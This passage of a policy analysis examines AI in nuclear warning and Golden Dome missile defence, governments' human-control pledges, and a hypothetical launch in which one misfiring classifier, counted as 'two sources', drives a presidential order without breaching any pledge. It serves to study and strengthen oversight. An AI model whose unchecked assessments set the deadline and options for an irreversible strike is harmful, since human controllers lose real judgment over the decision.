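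| Shared inputs | One planned satellite for warning and defence | Existing warning sensors and a large new constellation could serve both |
| Testability | Nobody could stage an attack by thousands of warheads | Tests against a few missiles are feasible, but results so far are secret |

The biggest change since SDI is the size of the attack the system is meant to stop. SDI's designers had to consider thousands of warheads, whereas the boost-phase layer in CBO's estimate faces ten missiles, and CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system. The order still calls for defence against major powers, but Berkowitz lists only accidental, unauthorised, rogue, decapitation and coercive attacks as ones Golden Dome would defend against. That list does not include an all-out Russian attack.

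Launch has become much cheaper. Older studies that CBO used in 2025 assumed $9,800 to $10,600 a pound (about $22,000 to $23,000 a kilogram), according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). Launch made up roughly two-fifths of the total cost in those estimates. In 2026 CBO assumed $500 a kilogram, a price it expects from the next generation of heavy rockets, and launch fell to less than 5 per cent of the space layer's cost. Whether the layer is affordable now depends on the number of interceptors, which cheaper launch does not reduce because it does not bring satellites closer to their targets.

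Supporters also point to better computers and sensors. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* argues that a comprehensive shield is more achievable now than it was in the 1980s. This seems right for tracking and for coordinating many weapons, which worried the Eastport Study Group. Faster computers would also leave slightly more of the boost phase for human judgment, but they would not show whether a launch was an attack, a test or a space mission.

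A smaller task weakens Parnas's objection that no realistic test was possible. Engineers could launch several target missiles at once, and crews have used Patriot and similar systems in combat. Tests still could not reproduce an unknown enemy's decoys or a nuclear explosion near the sensors. Holmes said the command-and-control system had passed its tests "with flying colors", but the Pentagon has not disclosed what the tests involved. Defense Daily reported that Guetlein described two major successes, one of them in autumn 2025, without giving details. By the 5 per cent standard used earlier, two successes in two independent trials would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 78 per cent. The tests may have been far more informative than that, but outsiders cannot check.

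### Defeating missiles before launch

The executive order calls for capabilities "to defeat missile attacks prior to launch and in the boost phase". The White House summary, in The American Presidency Project's *Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome Missile Defense Shield for* (2025), refers to defeating "salvoes" before launch. Neither text identifies the weapons or who would decide to use them. Defeating missiles before launch could involve any of the "left of launch" methods, from cyberattacks to air strikes.

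A small missile defence is much more useful to a government that is willing to attack first. The Atlantic Council cites an American intelligence projection that North Korea will have 50 ICBMs by 2035. CBO's boost-phase layer could engage ten at a time. If the United States destroyed 40 before launch, that layer could in principle engage the remaining ten, at far less cost than a constellation built for 50.

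That government would need to know that a launch was coming, and an AI forecast could affect offensive decisions by providing that warning. Under the test used earlier for a mistaken firing, acting is worthwhile if the chance that the forecast is right exceeds C/(B + C), where B is now the benefit of acting on a true forecast and C is the harm from acting on a false one. The ratios in the table are invented.

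| Response to a forecast of launch | C as a share of B | Chance of launch that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Put the interceptors on alert | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Disrupt the launch with a cyberattack | 10% | 9% |
| Bomb the launchers | 100% | 50% |

A forecast of 10 per cent would justify alerting the interceptors and, on these numbers, a cyberattack, but not bombing. Against a nuclear power with missiles likely to survive, bombing on a false forecast could do many times more harm than bombing on a correct one would do good, so the probability needed to justify it would approach certainty. The danger is that developers might tune a model to warn the defence early, because false alarms do little harm there, and that officers planning strikes would then receive the same "launch likely" message. The display would need to show the probability and the evidence, and each command would need its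 own threshold.

Even a well-calibrated forecast would be hard to check once someone had acted on it. If the United States destroys a missile on its launcher, it may never learn whether the enemy meant to fire it. Developers who counted every such strike as a successful prediction would train the model to treat any false alarms among them as correct. The enemy might also respond to a strike by firing its remaining missiles, so a false forecast could cause the attack it predicted.

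No public document shows that Golden Dome will include a forecasting model with authority to start an attack. *Golden Dome* (2025), a vendor-written article in Military Embedded Systems, proposes using AI to combine cyberattacks with other methods against missiles before launch, but this is only evidence of what the vendor would like to sell.

### Russian and Chinese objections, and the American answer

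In May 2025 Russia and China jointly stated that the United States was using Golden Dome to undermine their ability to retaliate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025). Russia had already objected to much smaller American defences on the same grounds. It had unsuccessfully sought legally binding guarantees that those defences would not be aimed at its forces, and in 2018 President Putin announced new nuclear weapons designed to get past them.

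Berkowitz told Congress the opposite, that a defence protecting American cities and retaliatory forces would reduce an enemy's incentive to strike first. Asked about destabilising effects, General Chance Saltzman, head of the Space Force, said the government had a responsibility to protect its citizens. He later said adversaries had already put interceptors in space. His staff explained that he meant systems such as anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground or the air, and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm. None of these can shoot down an ICBM, so the comparison does not address the Russian and Chinese complaint about retaliation.

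Berkowitz's argument is sound if the enemy is considering an attack on American silos or command posts. The objection is that the United States could strike first and then use the defence to stop whatever missiles survive, as Moscow feared with SDI. That fear is hard for Russia to justify in the planned first stage, which is designed to stop missiles from rogue states. The Atlantic Council cites an estimate of 330 Russian ICBMs and 192 submarine-launched missiles. Even if an American attack destroyed every ICBM, the submarines at sea could probably fire more missiles than the first stage could stop.

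The objection is stronger against the 2035 version, whose size is not public, especially if the United States also acquires the means to destroy missiles before launch. Russia and China have to order missiles and submarines years ahead, so they are likely to prepare for the system in the executive order rather than the one due in 2028. CBO thought they might enlarge their arsenals even though their existing forces could overwhelm its notional defence. They could also prepare to launch sooner. China was already moving towards launch on warning before Trump signed the order, but Golden Dome gives Chinese commanders another reason not to absorb an attack before retaliating.

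## Commitments to human control and what would make them effective

The Pentagon has not explained who may fire Golden Dome's interceptors, but several governments have promised that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. The promises cover different parts of the command system, and none provides for inspections or penalties.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States pledged to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge to warning and advice. Britain and France adopted similar policies later that year. There is no public sign that the Trump administration has withdrawn the American pledge.

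Chris McGuire, a former official who suggested a pledge of this kind at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon officials found the idea odd and let it through partly because they had bigger worries. He objects when people turn the principle into "no AI in NC3", because he expects AI to greatly improve early warning. He thinks the limit should apply to the decision to use the weapons.

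On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping endorsed the narrower principle that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior White House official for arms control, told the same programme that he would not call this an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. Depp and Scharre, in War on the Rocks, still consider it "a valuable first step".

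Congress wrote a related principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The act states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. It sets no penalty. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could launch without meaningful human control, but it did not pass during that Congress.

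| Date | Who | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | National policy, which a president can change |
| 2022 | Britain and France | Actions critical to informing and executing "sovereign decisions" | National policy |
| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching political statements |
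| December 2024 | US Congress | Execution of the president's decision | Statute, but only a statement of policy |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Recommendation |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by an American account | Major military actions | Spoken; no published text |

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, uses the strongest language. It "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems will not, on their own, start a decision to use nuclear weapons. Such resolutions do not bind states. The UN recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain and France voted against. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance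 of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

Britain, France and the United States voted against a resolution on nuclear command that resembles their own policies. The American delegation said a companion resolution on military AI could lead to centralised global control of a critical technology, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* attributes the vote on nuclear command to the same outlook. A government that has set its own limit may also reject a similar one that other states could later interpret.

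The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could have produced a text that the nuclear powers agreed to, but it ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control, explicitly including control of early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. But India, one of the nine, had told a UN committee in October that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026)).

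Russia is not known to have made a comparable pledge, and it voted against both UN resolutions. It may be more cautious in practice, since Soviet leaders never ran Perimeter in the automatic mode that some officials had discussed. On 19 November 2026, President Putin joined Xi and Trump in Shenzhen in a declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which relays the South China Morning Post, had reported talks on human control of nuclear decisions around the summit. If the talks took place, they did not lead to any mention of AI in the declaration (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026).

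### What came of the US-China dialogue

In September 2026, Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange by November, and the Chinese government expected it in November, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

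The most specific result is oral. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the vaguer Chinese version, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

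China and the United States had also declined to sign a non-binding pledge on military AI in February, which 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain accepted (Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use*). They seem more willing to endorse a single sentence about human control than a list of practices, such as testing and training, that would specify what that control requires.

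### A launch that keeps every pledge

These texts all address whether a person is present, but a person may give the order while machines supply the evidence, the options and the deadline. The hypothetical case below shows how a faulty assessment could then determine the decision without violating any of the commitments.

Suppose the United States is fighting a conventional war at sea against a nuclear power. Sabotage has disabled the radar that watches the nearest stretch of ocean. Two groups of infrared satellites use the same missile classifier, whose training data did not include tankers burning under thin cloud at sunset. The president is already in a command post with advisers.

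| Minute | What the machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The classifier labels the light from the tankers as six missiles from a submarine | |
| 3 | The second group of satellites searches where the first track directs it, and the classifier repeats its mistake | |
| 4 | A fusion program reports six missiles, "two sources" | Officers check that the satellites are working and report high confidence |
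| 5 | A planning tool lists four strikes and a deadline of minute 8 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president |
| 7 | | The president chooses a strike and gives the order |
| 7–14 | Computers transmit the message | Crews authenticate it and launch |
| 15 | | No warhead arrives |

The deadline assumes a 15-minute flight and RAND's seven minutes for execution. In the earlier crisis example, two independent alarms have a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. These two came from one classifier, so the correct figure is 50 per cent, the same as for a single alarm. If the president would order a launch only above 90 per cent, describing the alarms as "two sources" changed the decision from not launching to launching.

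The classifier's estimate of the launch location also determined the president's deadline. If it had placed the launches in the enemy's missile fields, a 30-minute flight away, the president would have had until minute 23. By then, radars elsewhere would have had time to show that no missiles were coming.

The president made the decision, which satisfies the 2024 statement and Bessent's 2026 account. The crews took the positive action that Congress wanted. Officers oversaw the command system, as the UN resolution demands, and no machine started a decision to launch on its own. A person was even in the loop for "informing" the president, because officers reviewed the assessment before passing it on.

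The scenario requires several failures at once and is not an estimate of how likely such a war is. Officers might well have rejected the report, as their predecessors did in 1980, or insisted on radar evidence under the rule of dual phenomenology. But that rule is a military procedure that none of the pledges requires.

Under a stricter reading of the American pledge, a person would have to examine the evidence and be able to reject it, so a quick check that the satellites are working would not be enough. That would close part of the gap, but the pledge does not specify which reading applies. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the United States and China cannot use the same words for different degrees of automation, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.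 Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

Agahi cites an example from conventional war of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. It is unclear how far AI contributed to the choice of target.

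### Keeping track of where evidence comes from

Completely separate sensors for missile defence and nuclear warning would prevent one satellite's error from reaching both systems. The United States would have to buy and protect a second constellation, on top of the $154 billion it already expects to spend on NC3 over ten years. Separation could also deprive nuclear officers of useful evidence, such as the fact that a missile defence radar has detected nothing.

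Separate software is cheaper than separate satellites. One satellite could send its measurements to two programs written by different teams, one for the defence and one for nuclear warning. Suppose 5 per cent of false alarms have a common cause, and half of those causes are in the software. Removing the software causes would cut false double alarms, in which both systems raise a false alarm at once, from 51 to about 26 in a million half-hours. In calm times, the chance that a double alarm was real would rise from 2 to 4 per cent. The gain is modest because both programs could still misread sunlight in the measurements they share.

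Pravda.Ru also mentions one-way data links, which let intelligence reach a command centre but block any signal back to the network that analysed it. These links could stop an intruder in the command centre from extracting data. They would change nothing in the tanker case, because the false report was travelling in the permitted direction.

Access to raw data would have helped there. A burning tanker moving at 15 knots covers less than half a kilometre in a minute, while a missile climbs tens of kilometres. An analyst who saw the position and brightness of each source over time, before the classifier labelled it, could have noticed that the six "missiles" were barely moving. The president has no time to study such data, so the system would need trained analysts on every shift with authority to interrupt the briefing. A 30-second interruption would take up an eighth of a four-minute deliberation.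 Some raw infrared data also means little without processing, so designers would have to choose what to show, and their choice could hide the classifier's error.

A display could show the source of every report. In this case it might have read: "Satellite group A: six missiles. Satellite group B: directed by A, same classifier. Radar: out of service." Programmers would have to make the system label each report when the sensor takes its measurement, because nobody can reliably separate the sources once a fusion program has merged them into one track. Adding labels to decades-old systems would be slow and expensive. Officers may also ignore a screen full of labels, so the main display would need to show the number of independent sources and let officers open the details in one step.

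A ban on counting one source twice would turn the label into a rule that reports relying on the same sensor, classifier or earlier track count as one until an officer shows otherwise. But almost all systems share something, if only a clock or a power supply, so a strict ban would discard real evidence. In the crisis example, with a 5 per cent common cause, a double alarm has a 95 per cent chance of being true, but officers who counted it as a single alarm would put the chance at 50 per cent. A partial discount would be more accurate if engineers knew the size of the common cause, but they can only estimate it. Because nobody can reverse a launch, undercounting the evidence seems better than overcounting it.

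### Testing the machines and the crews

A team that does not work for the developer should choose the unfamiliar inputs used in testing. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude. An independent team could test such software with harmless objects that share those features, such as research rockets, and with scenes its developers had never considered.

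This would cost little compared with satellites. Its weakness is that testers also have limited imaginations. A model that handled 100 kinds of unfamiliar source without a mistake could still fail on 3 per cent of such kinds, assuming the 100 were a fair sample. Developers will also train the model on whatever the testers reveal, so the testers have to keep inventing new cases or withhold some.

Numerical failure standards already exist for the other half of the problem, ensuring that crews receive and carry out valid launch orders. Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute obtained a 2020 STRATCOM instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems. His *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) reports that STRATCOM rates the radio link between its airborne launch posts and the missile silos as satisfactory at 99 per cent connectivity and unacceptable below 96 per cent. The military services must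 also estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch message and carry it out in time.

These figures measure positive control. A standard for negative control could limit how often a false warning reaches a senior conference, or set the share of planted errors that crews must catch. This standard would have to be far stricter than the one for radios. A warning system that was correct in 99 per cent of quiet half-hours would produce about 175 false alarms a year. A limit of one false alarm in a million half-hours would be much safer, but confirming that a system met it would take the 171 years of testing calculated earlier.

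A number can also create false confidence. Hayes argues that the existing methods may overstate how reliable the command system would be in wartime and so make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. He quotes General John Hyten, who said in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in his 27 months as STRATCOM's commander, but could not effectively explain why the system worked so well. A standard would therefore have to specify the conditions of each test, especially jamming and damage. Hayes adds that AI-enabled systems need measures that the instruction lacks, including one for the reliability of the algorithms.

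Drills in rejecting false machine advice address automation bias directly. Instructors would plant a false assessment without warning the crew and record whether anyone challenged it. To show with the usual 95 per cent confidence that a crew catches at least 95 per cent of such errors, instructors would need 59 drills in a row without a miss (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). At one drill a week, that would take more than a year, and the crew may change in the meantime.

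Crews who see many false warnings in training might learn to reject true ones, a risk that also worried Harold Brown in 1980. The drills would have to include realistic attacks and mark crews down both for accepting false warnings and for rejecting true ones. The drills would also have to run on computers with no connection to the live network, to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979.

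### More time and outside evidence

More time to decide protects against errors whose cause nobody has identified. In the tanker case, a president who had decided beforehand to ride out an attack would have waited until minute 15 and found that nothing had exploded, whether the fault lay in the sensor, the classifier or the count of sources.

Like Blair's proposal to withhold retaliation for 24 hours, this would require the government to pay to ensure that submarines, communications and successors to the president can survive an attack. Changing what the planning tool displays would cost less. A deadline of minute 8 applies only to launching the ICBMs before impact, so the tool could also show which forces would remain if the president waited. Defenders of prompt launch could reasonably object if the display exaggerated how many would survive.

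States could also exchange warning data. At the end of 1999, Russian and American officers in Colorado watched together for false alarms that computers' switch to the year 2000 might cause. In 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Such a centre might have prevented the alarm over a Norwegian rocket in January 1995.

Exchanges work best when the alarm concerns a third country or an ordinary test. They help less when one participant suspects the other of attacking, because an attacker would deny it just as an innocent government would. Sharing detailed data would also reveal where each side's sensors are weak. Governments could reduce that risk by sharing only launch times, locations and directions, after a delay of perhaps a minute, but an enemy could still learn which launches the sensors had missed.

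According to The Straits Times, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only people to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks between the United States and China on the other country's nuclear command system. If a program exceeded its instructions and entered such a system anyway, the government responsible might use the channel for AI incidents that the two countries announced in September to quickly explain what had happened, though the other government would still have to decide whether to believe it.

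### What governments could show one another

Inspectors can count missiles and measure silos, but they cannot tell from a satellite photograph whether the information on an officer's screen is a machine's guess. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that each military keeps its use of AI a closely guarded secret. A government that opened its warning software to a rival would help the rival find inputs that deceive the software. Even a full inspection would soon be out of date, since programmers can replace the software overnight.

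War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the US-China arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement. It treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Governments could disclose a good deal for that purpose.

The physical steps of a launch are the easiest part to verify. According to Hayes, the United States simulates Minuteman launches twice a year. Foreign observers could watch such a test and see that nothing happens until the crew act, without learning any codes, but they could not confirm that there is no other way to launch. Perimeter's command rockets could bypass the missile crews, and the American E-6B can launch Minuteman missiles from the air, so a demonstration in one launch centre proves little about the entire system.

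Governments could also publish their rules for human review, as the UN resolution asks, and the kinds of test they use, while withholding the thresholds and results. Domestic auditors with security clearances, such as GAO in the United States, could check whether the forces follow the rules and publish a short finding. A finding from an auditor that sometimes criticises its own government is more believable than a ministry's assurance, though a rival might still distrust it.

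A government could use a cryptographic hash to prove that it had not rewritten its review procedure, though not that officers had followed it. A hash function turns a document or program into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the original changes the string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the original from it. The government could give a rival the string today and, after a dispute, show the procedure to an agreed inspector, who would check that it produced the same string.

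### The argument that detailed limits would weaken deterrence

Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that retaliation will come, and some limits could weaken that belief. If the United States announced that it would never launch without radar confirmation, an enemy would have a strong reason to destroy the radars first. A public rule that only certain people may act would show an enemy whom to kill. In Asia Financial, Dutch Defence Minister Ruben Brekelmans describes a related "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to be more limited than their adversaries.

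An experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz gives the argument some empirical support. According to a Bulgarian news report, Fakti.bg's *Изкуственият интелект може да направи ядрените заплахи по-убедителни*, they asked more than 100 sitting British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had attacked Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons against NATO if it intervened. In one version people controlled the threatened strike, and in the other an automated system would respond when it detected intervention.

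With the automated threat, the public were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and the politicians were about 9 per cent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Many participants did not change their position. The experiment measured reactions to an aggressor's threat, and a country whose submarines can already retaliate after any attack would probably gain less from automation. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that governments would have a reason to claim falsely that they had automated their weapons. A rival could not easily check that claim either, and might respond by automating its own weapons.

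The objection is stronger for some limits than for others. An enemy learns little that is useful from a rule that displays must identify their sources, or that crews must practise rejecting false advice. Publishing how long a president would wait, or what evidence would be enough to launch, would reveal much more. Governments could adopt those thresholds in secret, since a longer wait can prevent a mistaken launch whether or not the enemy knows about it. But the enemy's commanders would then still expect a prompt launch and plan their own forces accordingly.
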